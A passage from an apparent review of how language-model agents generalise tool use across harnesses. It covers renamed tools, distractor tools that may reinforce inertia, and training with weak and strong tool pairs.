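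| Which tools are available | Call the usual tool even when it is missing | Call the usual tool whenever it is available |
| Irrelevant extra tools | Call any tool that sounds roughly right | Ignore tools with an unfamiliar purpose |
| Call format and control flow | Write every call in the same format | Use the same kinds of tools in every harness |

Renaming tools during training can thus teach a model to choose tools by what they do rather than by their names. That is enough when a supplier renames a function or replaces it with an equivalent one. But if the model always answered questions with a web search during training, renaming the search tool does not teach it to try an image search.

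Distractors could even make inertia worse. If every extra tool in training is useless, an agent never loses reward by ignoring unfamiliar tools. None of these studies tested for this, but mixing some useful new tools with the distractors would be a sensible precaution.

A model can learn to compare tools only if the better choice changes during training. He and colleagues trained with pairs of weak and strong tools, and Song and colleagues' model learned through RL when A* was worth calling. Even after such training, an agent may not be able to tell from the descriptions which of two similar tools is more reliable, so it may have to try both and compare the results.
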